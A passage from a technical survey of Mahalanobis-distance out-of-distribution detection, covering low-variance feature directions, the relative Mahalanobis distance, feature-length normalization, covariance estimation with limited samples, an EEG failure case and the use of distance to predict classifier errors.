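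*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) suggests why directions that a classifier ignores can hold useful information. The last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 dimensions of its feature space have no effect on the scores. Training pulls the features of all inputs, even unfamiliar ones, towards the known classes, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. Training has little influence on the ignored dimensions, where the network stays closer to its random starting state and its features still reflect properties of the input. Zöngür and colleagues add that an ignored direction need not be a low-variance one, so their argument supports Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation without proving it.

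Medical images show a similar pattern. *MaRS* (2026) compared the deviations of unfamiliar images with the variance of familiar ones in each direction. The ratio of deviation to variance was 1.64 times larger in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones.

### New objects in familiar-looking photographs

The result can be the reverse for near-OOD images. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and plotted the average of each term for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 test images. In the 120 directions with the highest variance, the terms were clearly larger for CIFAR-10. In the remaining directions, the averages were about the same for both datasets, but these terms made up a large part of the total, and their random variation hid the difference in the first 120.

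Partial distances confirmed this. As Ren and colleagues added directions in order of decreasing variance, the AUROC rose to 79.72 with 76 directions and then fell. When they started with the lowest-variance directions, detection was worse without the highest-variance ones. The label-free distance, which had matched the class-based one on house numbers, scored 52.88, little better than guessing.

The figure of 79.72 is somewhat optimistic, because Ren and colleagues chose the best number of directions by trying every value on the test images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much such tuning can add by tuning one constant in a related distance score, either on the OOD collection used for the test or on other OOD collections. Tuning on the test collection gave an AUROC 0.52 points higher on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 1.53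 points higher on CIFAR-100.

### Many small deviations or a few large ones

The two studies are compatible if far-OOD and near-OOD inputs deviate in different ways. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in texture, layout and subject, so they can deviate a little in hundreds of directions at once. Suppose their variance is 1.2 times that of familiar images along 500 of the 512 directions. Each of those directions then contributes 1.2 on average instead of 1, which adds 100 to the distance. If the features are Gaussian, the distances of familiar images have a standard deviation of about 32. The house numbers therefore lie about three standard deviations above the average, although no single direction looks unusual.

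CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same large collection of small web photographs, so their images differ mainly in the objects they show. A new kind of object should therefore mostly affect the directions that distinguish objects. If it adds 30 to the distance along those directions, the total is still within one standard deviation of the average for familiar images.

Zöngür and colleagues found the same division with other scores. In their tests, the ignored directions separated far-OOD images better than the full set of features did. On near-OOD images, methods that clip or rescale features worked better when restricted to the directions that determine the class scores.

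The division is only a tendency, though. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) tested three CLIP-type models, which learn by matching images with captions, without training them on the reference classes. Discarding the directions that held the last 1% or 5% of the variance improved the AUROC of the plain distance in 22 of 24 comparisons, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. For MetaCLIP2 with ImageNet as the reference set, the far-OOD AUROC rose from 82.8 to 90.6 and the near-OOD AUROC from 73.9 to 75.9. Their explanation is that a new dataset fills only part of such a model's feature space, so some directions have almost no variance, and dividing by such small variances magnifies noise.

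Müller and Hein also report that Mahalanobis-based detectors do worse than other methods on some very simple far-OOD test sets. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, added and removed directions in a range of image models. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions to come close to their best FPR95, while others needed most of them. One vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance directions. So knowing whether the expected inputs are near-OOD or far-OOD is not enough to decide which directions to keep.

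### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues proposed a score that needs no such decision. Alongside the class Gaussians, they fit one background Gaussian to all the training vectors, ignoring the labels, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. This is the same fit as in the label-free distance MD₀. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) to class k is

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD₀(z)

and the score is the smallest value over all classes. Since MD₀ is the same for every class, the nearest class stays the same, and the score is just the plain distance minus MD₀.

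The idea comes from earlier work on generative models, whose raw densities can fail at OOD detection, while a ratio of two densities does better. RMD is such a ratio on a logarithmic scale. Writing out the log-densities of the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian and subtracting gives

log p_k(z) − log p₀(z) = −½ RMD_k(z) + ½ log(|Σ₀| / |Σ|)

The last term is a constant, so a low RMD means that the class Gaussian fits the vector much better than the background Gaussian does. An unusual feature that lowers the vector's density under both Gaussians by the same factor does not change the score.

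Subtracting a second density can help even when the densities are not Gaussian. Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with normalizing flows, a more flexible kind of density model. Using the ratio instead of the class density alone raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 76.10 to 78.34. For language models, researchers have fitted the background density to web text instead of the reference set.

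### Which directions cancel

The covariance of the whole training set is the sum of two parts:

Σ₀ = Σ + B

Here Σ is the tied within-class covariance, and B is the covariance of the class means, weighted by class size. With K classes, B has rank at most K − 1, because the K class means span at most K − 1 dimensions around their overall mean.

It is always possible to choose coordinates in which the variance within classes is 1 in every direction and B is diagonal, with entries b₁, b₂ and so on. Put the overall mean at zero, and let y_j and m_kj be the j-th coordinates of the new vector and of the mean of class k. Then

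RMD_k(z) = sum over j of [ (y_j − m_kj)² − y_j² / (1 + b_j) ]

Along a direction where all the class means coincide, b_j and m_kj are both zero, so the term is y_j² − y_j² = 0 for any y_j, and the direction does not affect the relative distance. Where the class means lie far apart, b_j is large and the second part of the term is small, so the direction counts almost as much as in the plain distance.

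For a network trained on CIFAR-10, therefore, at most nine directions affect RMD. For CIFAR-100 the limit is 99, close to the 120 directions in which Ren and colleagues saw a difference. ImageNet's 1,000 classes can span all 768 dimensions of a typical vision transformer's feature space, so every direction may cancel only partially. If b_j is 0.1, for example, a large displacement along that direction keeps about 9% of its weight.

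### Two classes and a hundred shared dimensions

Suppose two equally common classes have means at −3 and +3 on the first axis and are identical in 100 other dimensions. Within each class, the noise has a variance of 1 in every dimension. A new kind of input lies at 0 on the first axis, midway between the classes, and is typical of both classes in the other 100 dimensions.

A new input's position on the class axis adds 3² = 9 to its plain distance, while a familiar input's adds 1 on average. The shared dimensions add an average of 100 to both, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. The average distance is therefore only about 8 higher for new inputs, which is small compared with that spread, and the AUROC is about 0.65.

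For the background Gaussian, the variance on the class axis is 1 + 9 = 10, because it includes the spread between the class means. In the shared dimensions it is still 1. Four inputs show the effect of the subtraction:

| Input | Position on the class axis | Sum over the shared dimensions | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |
| New, midway | 0 | 100 | 109 | 100 | 9 |
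| New, midway, with little noise | 0 | 85 | 94 | 85 | 9 |
| Odd in the shared dimensions only | 3 | 160 | 160 | 160.9 | −0.9 |

By plain distance, the third input looks more familiar than the first. Both midway inputs have an RMD score of 9, and only about one familiar input in 8,000 scores higher, so RMD separates the midway inputs from familiar ones almost perfectly.

Ren and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Their new inputs lay eight standard deviations beyond the nearest class mean on the class axis, which adds 64 to the distance. The noise from the other dimensions had a standard deviation of about 45. The AUROC was 83.13 for the plain distance and 100 for RMD.

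### Gains before and after fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues compared the two distances on real images, DNA sequences and text. The DNA task uses sequences from ten types of bacteria as the reference set and sequences from 60 other types as OOD inputs. The text task, CLINC, consists of short requests to a digital assistant, and its OOD inputs are requests that fit none of the assistant's functions. ViT is a vision transformer. BERT is a language model, and a separate version of it was pretrained on DNA.

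| Task | Network | Training | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | From scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | From scratch | 88.49 | 89.71 |
| Bacterial DNA | Convolutional network | From scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ViT | Pretrained only | 67.19 | 79.91 |
| CLINC | BERT | Pretrained only | 75.48 | 91.98 |
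| Bacterial DNA | BERT | Pretrained only | 48.46 | 60.36 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | ViT | Fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| CLINC | BERT | Fine-tuned | 97.92 | 97.62 |
| Bacterial DNA | BERT | Fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 |

RMD did better than the plain distance with every network trained from scratch or only pretrained. Its lead over simpler scores was smaller. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 80.14 with the same Wide ResNet, less than a point below RMD.

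Fine-tuning on the reference classes improved detection with both distances, on images and on requests. The plain distance gained more, and after fine-tuning it slightly outperformed the relative distance. Fine-tuning therefore improved detection far more than the choice of score did. With ViT, it raised the plain distance's AUROC by 27 points.

Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes the shared features that interfere with detection. Shrinking these features would not be enough, because the distance divides each direction by its own variance, so every direction would still add 1 on average. Another possibility, based on the worked example, is that fine-tuning makes each class more compact relative to the gaps between classes. If the class means were 10 standard deviations from the centre instead of 3, the midway input would add 100 to the distance, seven times the noise, and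 the plain distance would detect it.

DNA was the exception, with RMD still scoring 16 points higher than the plain distance after fine-tuning, but RMD only matched maximum softmax probability, which scored 72.02. The plain distance was also unstable on this task. With the convolutional network, its AUROC fell from 66.19 after 50,000 training steps to 53.10 after 500,000, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. RMD improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. During the fine-tuning of BERT, the plain distance briefly reached 77.49, higher than RMD's final score, but identifying that stopping point would have required OOD examples.

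### Novelty that does not separate classes

The subtraction removes any signal in the shared directions along with the noise. The fourth input in the worked example has a plain distance more than four standard deviations above the average, but its RMD is the same as a typical input's. No matter how unusual it became in the shared dimensions, its RMD would not change.

This matters for inputs like the house numbers, which Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet could detect from directions that hardly help to tell the ten classes apart. RMD discards most of what those directions contribute to the plain distance. Detection need not collapse, since the nine highest-variance directions alone still reached 88.09.

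Whether that is a drawback depends on what the score is for. If a new camera or scanner shifts features mostly along the shared directions, RMD does not detect the change. That may help when the score is used to predict wrong answers, but a hospital that wants a warning about unfamiliar scanners would not get one.

A network can discard what makes an input new before any distance is computed. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which an input consists of a class signal plus variation unrelated to the class. If a network has learned to keep only the class signal, changes in the unrelated variation barely affect its features, so neither MD nor RMD can detect them from those features.

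### Tests since 2025

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the plain distance and RMD on near-OOD images with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one Ren and colleagues used. The average AUROC over four near-OOD pairs was 68.78 for the plain distance and 84.71 for RMD. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 54.6 for the plain distance and 77.69 for RMD. On this pair, the two studies' results differed by 20 points for the plain distance and about three for RMD, so RMD seems to depend less on the network.

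A simple nearest-neighbour score averaged 85.37 in the same tests, slightly better than RMD. Guo and colleagues' method shrinks the covariance along the part of each new feature vector that lies in the low-variance directions. It raised the average score of the plain distance to 79.83, still well below RMD, and that of RMD to only 85.48.

Results on ImageNet are more mixed. Janiak and colleagues measured average FPR95 across five OOD collections. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet but not fine-tuned on the 1,000 reference classes, RMD lowered this average from 53.2% to 39.8%. For EVA02, a similarly trained model, it fell from 56.5% to 36.7%. Across twelve models fine-tuned on the reference classes, both distances gave 37.2%. This agrees with the pattern Ren and colleagues found.

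But RMD does not always help when a model has not been fine-tuned. With DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, RMD raised the average FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4% and did worse on all five collections.

The individual collections also fit the near-OOD explanation only in part. Janiak and colleagues report results for 22 models, and the number for which RMD lowered FPR95 varied widely:

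| OOD collection | Type in OpenOOD | Models for which RMD did better |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | Near-OOD | 17 of 22 |
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 5 of 22 |
| Textures | Far-OOD | 12 of 22 |

The results on NINCO and on Textures, a collection of close-up photographs of surfaces, are roughly as expected. The SSB-hard results are not, although most of the losses there were small and neither distance worked well. Each accepted between 58% and 88% of the unfamiliar images, depending on the model. RMD was designed for near-OOD inputs, so its poor results on one of the two near-OOD collections are a reason to test it on the kind of new inputs expected in use.

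RMD is still competitive with newer scores. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a version of RMD that first rescales every feature vector to the same length. With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this version averaged an AUROC of 88.07 over five OOD datasets, similar to the paper's new method.

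## Getting a sound fit: feature length, covariance and sample size

The Mahalanobis distance can work well with one network and badly with another that classifies just as accurately. Müller and Hein compared two ImageNet models on NINCO, a near-OOD collection. At the FPR95 threshold, the distance score accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with ViT-B16-augreg, a slightly less accurate vision transformer. Much of the difference comes from how well class means and a shared covariance matrix describe each model's features.

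Anyone fitting the score has to choose a layer, decide whether to rescale the feature vectors, pick a covariance estimator, and collect enough examples. The last two depend on each other because some estimators need far more examples than others.

### The layer

The penultimate layer is the usual choice. A tied covariance has less theoretical support in earlier layers, because the link between the softmax and Gaussian classes only concerns the features that feed the softmax. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) compared a tied covariance with a separate one for each class at three depths of several image networks. On average, separate covariances raised the AUROC by 1.5 points at the last of the three layers, 6.0 points at the middle one and 9.0 points at the earliest.

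Lee and colleagues classified held-out images by the nearest class mean, a check that reveals a useless layer but not a poor fit. At the middle layer of a network for handwritten digits, the tied-covariance and separate-covariance versions both classified 98.6% of digits correctly. But when the test was to distinguish digits from pictures of clothing, the tied version had an AUROC of 75.3 and the separate version 93.5. Comparing layers usefully therefore also requires some unfamiliar inputs, of a different kind from those in the final test.

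### Why the length of a feature vector matters

The length, or norm, of a feature vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In high dimensions, vectors from a Gaussian have nearly the same length. The squared length averages tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖², where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances and ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of 45, so most lengths are within a few percent of 32.

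Müller and Hein fitted Gaussians to SwinV2-B's training features, drew random vectors from them, and compared the lengths of the two sets. The training features varied far more in length, both between classes and within them.

A small example shows how this spoils a tied covariance. Suppose two equally common classes have 100 features. Class A has a variance of 1 in every direction. Class B's vectors are scaled up by a factor of three, so its variance is 9. The tied variance is 5, which puts a typical member of A at a distance of 100 × 1/5 = 20 from its own mean and a typical member of B at 180. The threshold must be about 213 to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. A new input near A with twice A's usual variance scores only about 40, so it passes easily.

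Dividing every vector by its length gives the two classes nearly the same variance, provided the class means are long compared with the spread around them. Typical members of both classes then score about 100, and the threshold falls to about 124. The new input scores about 200, which exceeds the threshold, so it is flagged as out-of-distribution.

In SwinV2-B, longer feature vectors got larger distances, whether the images were familiar or not. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the feature vectors of the NINCO images by a constant. The detector rejected every image when they doubled the vectors and accepted every image when they halved them. It still accepted every image when they shrank the vectors to zero, because the fitted Gaussians were so broad that the origin counted as familiar.

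### Dividing by the length

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, replaces each vector z with z/‖z‖ before scoring. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction is left. The class means and covariance must also be estimated from the rescaled vectors.

The evaluation covered 44 ImageNet models on five OOD collections. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the plain distance (MD) and the relative distance (RMD).

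| Model | MD | MD, normalized | RMD | RMD, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |
| Average of 44 models, NINCO only | 53.8 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 43.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
| ViT-B16-augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| ViT-L16-augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| ResNet50 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |

Normalization improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 models. It also removed the relative distance's advantage: the plain distance then did better on average and about equally well on NINCO. ViM, the best detector outside the Mahalanobis family, averaged 41.9. On CIFAR-100, normalization lowered the average FPR95 of eight models from 52.5% to 44.1%.

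Normalization did not help the models in the last three rows of the table. Two of them are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned mix of image alterations and regularization. Their feature lengths already varied about as much as expected under a Gaussian, so normalization had little to correct. This was no longer true of a model fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings, and normalization lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%.

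For ResNet50, however, normalization reduced FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. ResNet101 showed the same pattern, although its overall average improved slightly. In these networks, feature length seems to have carried information useful for detecting far-OOD images, which normalization removed.

Normalization had its clearest effect on synthetic images. An earlier benchmark includes 17 kinds of artificial image, such as all-black or single-colour ones, that any detector should reject. Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images as in-distribution at the FPR95 threshold. The plain distance failed 5 of the 17 tests with a ConvNeXtV2 model, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-based vision transformer. The normalized distance failed none with any of the three. Images with little variation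 tend to produce weak activations and short feature vectors, which the plain distance scores as in-distribution.

However, the feature vectors of NINCO's natural photographs were often longer than those of ImageNet photographs, so short vectors are not a general sign of unfamiliar inputs.

### Checking the Gaussian fit

Plotting distance against feature length for held-out familiar inputs is the simplest check. If the two rise together, normalization is worth trying.

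A quantile plot shows whether the features have Gaussian tails. After subtracting each vector's class mean, we take the values along one direction, divide them by their standard deviation and sort them. We then plot each value against the standard normal value at the same rank. Gaussian data follow the diagonal. In a standard normal distribution, one value in a thousand exceeds 3.09. If the corresponding value in the data is 5, the point lies well above the diagonal, so extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. Heavy tails on both sides bend the plot upwards at the right and downwards at the left. Müller and Hein found this shape in SwinV2 and in DeiT3, another vision transformer, and normalization brought both closer to the diagonal.

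The variance-deviation score tests the other assumption, that all classes share one covariance. For class i with its own covariance Σᵢ, let

A = Σ^(−½) (Σᵢ − Σ) Σ^(−½)

The matrix A gives the relative difference between the class's variance and the tied variance. Its average squared value over all directions u of length 1 is

E[(uᵀAu)²] = (2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2))

and the score is the mean of this over the classes. A score of 0 means that every class has exactly the tied covariance. In the two-class example, the variances of 1 and 9 each differ from the tied value of 5 by 80%, so the score is 0.8² = 0.64. The square root of the score is thus a typical relative error. For SwinV2-B the score fell from 0.26 to 0.12 with normalization, a drop in the typical error from about 51% to 35%. For ViT-B16-augreg it stayed at 0.05, or about 22%.

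The score is better for comparing two fits of the same model than for choosing between models. A ConvNeXtV2 model with a score of 0.23 had an FPR95 of 25.0%, while a vision transformer with a score of 0.12 had an FPR95 of 47.1%.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

A covariance matrix estimated from n vectors with n or more features is singular, which means it has no inverse. Subtracting the mean from the vectors leaves n differences that add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions. For example, three points in ordinary space always lie in a plane, and their variance at right angles to it is zero. Because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, any point off the plane would be infinitely far away. A tied fit, which uses one covariance matrix for all classes, loses one dimension for each class mean, so with K classes and d features it needs at least d + K examples.

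An invertible covariance matrix can still be a poor estimate. A sample underestimates the variance in some directions and overestimates it in others, and these errors don't cancel when the formula divides by the estimated variances. If the estimates in two directions are 0.5 and 1.5 times the true variance, their contributions to the squared distance are multiplied by 1/0.5 and 1/1.5, which average 1.33 rather than 1.

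For Gaussian data, the average of the inverted estimate is the true inverse multiplied by n/(n − d − 1). A fresh familiar vector is independent of the fit, so its average distance is about

d × n / (n − d − 1)

while the vectors used for fitting still average d. Here n is the effective sample size, the number of independent examples minus the number of fitted means. Ten crops of one photograph do not count as ten examples. With 1,024 features, the formula gives:

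| Effective sample size | Factor | Average distance of fresh familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 14.7 | about 15,000 |
| 2,048 | 2.00 | 2,050 |
| 5,120 | 1.25 | 1,280 |
| 10,240 | 1.11 | 1,138 |
| 102,400 | 1.01 | 1,034 |

When there are twice as many examples as features, distances roughly double. A threshold set on the fitting data would then reject nearly every new input, even those from the same distribution, so the threshold should come from held-out examples.

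Held-out examples do not solve the whole problem. Doubling every distance would leave the ranking unchanged, but the errors differ from one direction to another and add noise to the ranking. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated two Gaussian classes with 2,000 features and a cluster of new inputs 8 units from the nearer class. With 1,000 training vectors per class, the AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing. The covariance matrix was singular at that sample size, because 2,000 vectors centred on two class means span at most 1,998 dimensions. With 10,000 vectors per class, the AUROC came close to that of the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours and stayed above 80% with either sample size.

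If held-out familiar inputs have a larger average distance than the fitting data only because of sample size, the ratio of the two averages should be about n/(n − d − 1). A much larger ratio suggests another cause. For example, the network may place its training images closer to the class means than it places new ones.

Maciejewski and colleagues found signs of both effects in a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the gap between training and test distances with Welch's t statistic, the difference in means divided by its standard error. It averaged 40.1 with a separate covariance for each class, where the formula predicts a factor of 1.69, and 8.8 with a tied covariance, where the predicted factor is 1.04. Euclidean distance, which doesn't use a covariance, gave 8.9, so most of the gap that remained with the tied fit was probably due to the network.

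### Shrinkage, projection and robust estimates

When more data are not available, shrinkage is the standard repair. It mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ) Σ + ρ v I

Here v is the average variance over all features and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the estimated variances along two principal directions are 1.9 and 0.1, so v is 1. With ρ = 0.2 they become 1.72 and 0.28. A displacement of 1 along the second direction then adds 3.6 to the distance instead of 10. Any ρ above 0 also makes a singular matrix invertible.

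The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates ρ from the data to minimize the expected squared error in the entries of the matrix. This does not necessarily give the best detection, because shrinkage reduces the weight of low-variance directions, which distinguished the house-number images from in-distribution data in Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests.

A cruder version adds a small constant to the diagonal. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, added 10⁻⁵ to keep the inversion numerically stable. The effect of such a constant depends on the scale of the features. If vectors with 1,024 entries are normalized to length 1, their squared entries average about 0.001, so a constant of 10⁻⁵ could exceed the smallest variances.

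Projection reduces the number of dimensions instead. Ahuja and colleagues kept just enough principal components, the directions of highest variance, to retain 99.5% of the total variance, which sometimes removed 90% of the dimensions. With 2,048 examples, going from 1,024 features to 102 would reduce the inflation from a factor of 2 to 1.05. The drawback is again the loss of low-variance directions, but discarding them can help when they hold mostly noise, as Bolluyt and Comaniciu found with CLIP-type models.

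Robust estimation addresses a different problem, outliers in the reference set. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of examples, often little more than half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and bases the fit on that subset. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, this widened the gap between fitting and fresh points, even with more than five examples per dimension. A likely reason is that the method discards data. With 1,000 features, cutting the examples from 5,000 to 2,500 raises the inflation factor from 1.25 to 1.67. Their data contained no outliers, however, so the simulations could not test the method's benefit.

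One way to compare estimators without OOD inputs is to calculate the average log-density of held-out familiar vectors under each fit, including the log|Σ| term. If the fits use the same features, the one with the higher average describes the familiar data better.

### One covariance, one per class, or a mixture

Separate class covariances avoid the assumption that all classes have the same shape, but each needs enough examples of its own. Because log|Σ| then differs between classes, Ahuja and colleagues used the full log-density, which includes it. Maciejewski and colleagues compared the distances without that term. Their AUROC results, in percent, include a version that keeps only the variance of each feature:

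| Familiar and OOD images | Euclidean | Variances only | Tied covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 93.00 | 86.59 | 91.13 | 89.33 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 87.38 | 86.30 | 78.18 | 85.91 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 75.21 | 85.85 | 81.82 | 81.31 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 73.29 | 69.77 | 65.65 | 69.42 |

Euclidean distance was the best of the four in three comparisons and the worst in the other. The tied covariance was never the best and was the worst on both near-OOD pairs. None of these versions normalized the features. The separate covariances for CIFAR-100 are also suspect because each class has only 500 images for 1,664 features.

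A Gaussian mixture describes each class with several Gaussians, which suits a class with distinct subgroups or a curved shape. Ahuja and colleagues fitted mixtures with expectation–maximization, which alternates between assigning examples to components and refitting the components. They chose the number of components with a criterion that penalizes complexity. Mixtures raised the average AUROC over the tied fit by 2.0, 5.5 and 8.1 points at the three depths, about as much as one Gaussian per class did. Müller and Hein report that attempts to apply mixtures to already trained ImageNet models have so far failed.

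A tied fit also defines a mixture, with one Gaussian for each class, and the usual score considers only the nearest one. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the density of the whole mixture is the correct quantity. For equally common classes it gives the score

log(sum over c of exp(−½ MD_c(z)))

The largest term usually dominates the sum. In the earlier three-class example, with distances of 4.5, 16.5 and 44, the nearest class alone gives −2.250 and the full sum gives −2.248. The two scores differ by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 was 57.03% with the full sum and 57.01% with the nearest class.

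A tied covariance on normalized features is therefore a reasonable starting point. A separate covariance matrix for each class is worth trying at inner layers, or when each class has several times as many examples as there are features.

### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Two recent methods add further corrections to normalized features. In the dynamic covariance calibration of Guo and colleagues, f is the part of the new vector that lies in the low-variance directions, and r is the vector's difference from a class mean. The method replaces Σ with Σ − ffᵀ, which changes the squared distance to

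rᵀ(Σ − ffᵀ)⁻¹r = rᵀΣ⁻¹r − (rᵀΣ⁻¹f)² / (p − 1)

where p = fᵀΣ⁻¹f. Guo and colleagues describe the change as making the distance more sensitive along f. That would be true if p were below 1, but they report values far above 1 on ImageNet, where the last term lowers the distance. If the class mean has little in the low-variance directions, the term cancels most of what they contributed. The method then works rather like the relative distance, which may be why combining the two brought so little in the near-OOD tests.

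Normalization accounts for much of the method's gain. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average FPR95 over six OOD collections was 80.6% for the plain distance, 60.4% for a baseline with normalized features and 51.8% for the full method. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the three figures were 58.1%, 35.8% and 30.0%. The normalized baseline appears to use the covariance of the whole training set, so a version with a tied covariance might have come closer to the full method. With a vision transformer, the full method barely improved on the plain distance (26.9% against 27.1%).

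### Using the distances to all the classes

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. A familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. Suppose there are five classes and a familiar input has distances of 10, 100, 100, 100 and 100. Their variance is 1,296. A new input with distances of 10, 50, 50, 50 and 50 is just as close to its nearest class, but the variance is only 256. With a high score meaning an unfamiliar input, MahaVar is

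min over c of MD_c(z) − α × (variance of MD_c(z) over the classes)

where α sets the weight of the second term. Averaged over three ImageNet models and five OOD collections, the results in percent were:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 80.24 | 62.86 |
| Plain distance with variance term | 86.76 | 52.33 |
| Normalized distance | 87.75 | 47.42 |
| Normalized distance with variance term (MahaVar) | 88.64 | 44.74 |
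| Variance term alone | 59.91 | 88.90 |

Most of the improvement again came from normalization. The theory behind the variance term assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which is impossible when the number of classes exceeds the number of features by more than one. The AUROC gain over the normalized distance was about 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have more features than classes, but only 0.3 points for ViT-B, which has 768 features for 1,000 classes.

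The variance term also reintroduces a setting, α, that has to be tuned on OOD images. Kim and Yoon chose α on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test collections. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and raising α to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC of ResNet-50 from 92.75 to 89.30. A ratio-based version without α did slightly better than the tuned score on ResNet-50.

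### Brain recordings that look too familiar

Bomatter and Gouk showed that a conventional fit can go badly wrong. They trained networks on recordings of the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), one to separate normal from abnormal recordings and another to distinguish healthy people from people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They fitted class means and a tied covariance to the penultimate features, then tried to tell the original test recordings from altered copies. Each cell below gives the AUROC at three levels of alteration, ordered from mild to strong, except in the last row, which covers three schemes with no such order.

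| Alteration | Normal or abnormal | Dementia diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Slow activity filtered out | 0.348, 0.321, 0.285 | 0.263, 0.252, 0.153 |
| Fast activity filtered out | 0.500, 0.506, 0.541 | 0.501, 0.505, 0.519 |
| Higher sampling rate | 0.548, 0.594, 0.654 | 0.544, 0.586, 0.640 |
| Channels shuffled | 0.583, 0.741, 0.775 | 0.604, 0.763, 0.799 |
| Different reference electrodes | 0.851, 0.794, 0.786 | 0.925, 0.845, 0.861 |

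Filtering out slow activity pushed the AUROC well below chance, meaning that the altered recordings tended to score as more typical of the training data than the originals. Stronger filtering lowered the AUROC further. Reversing the score would not help, because it would then miss recordings with different reference electrodes.

Too small a sample is an unlikely cause, since the networks used only 64 filters per layer and each dataset covered more than a thousand people. Feature length is a more plausible cause. Filtering removes part of the signal, so the network may respond more weakly and produce shorter feature vectors, as the image models did with plain black pictures. Bomatter and Gouk did not test normalized features, but comparing the lengths of the feature vectors before and after filtering would be a quick check.

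## Using distance to predict a classifier's errors

Predicting a classifier's errors from distance assumes that the error rate rises with distance and that distant inputs account for a good share of the errors.

The second half of that assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a share u of all inputs is unfamiliar, and the classifier's error rate is e_u on unfamiliar inputs and e_f on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the unfamiliar inputs. The share of all errors that it catches is

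u e_u / (u e_u + (1 − u) e_f)

Suppose a detector flags exactly the unfamiliar inputs, and a classifier gets 50% of those wrong but only 5% of familiar ones. A flagged input is then ten times as likely to be misclassified as an unflagged one. If 2% of inputs are unfamiliar, the detector still catches only 17% of the errors, because familiar inputs are so much more common. If 20% are unfamiliar, it catches 71%. How well the same detector predicts errors therefore depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

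### Four inputs and two scores

A small example shows where distance and maximum softmax probability each fail. A classifier uses two features to sort product reviews into negative and positive. The class means are (−1, 0) for negative and (1, 0) for positive, and within each class the features are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. For a review at (a, b), the matching softmax gives the positive class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2a)), which does not depend on b.

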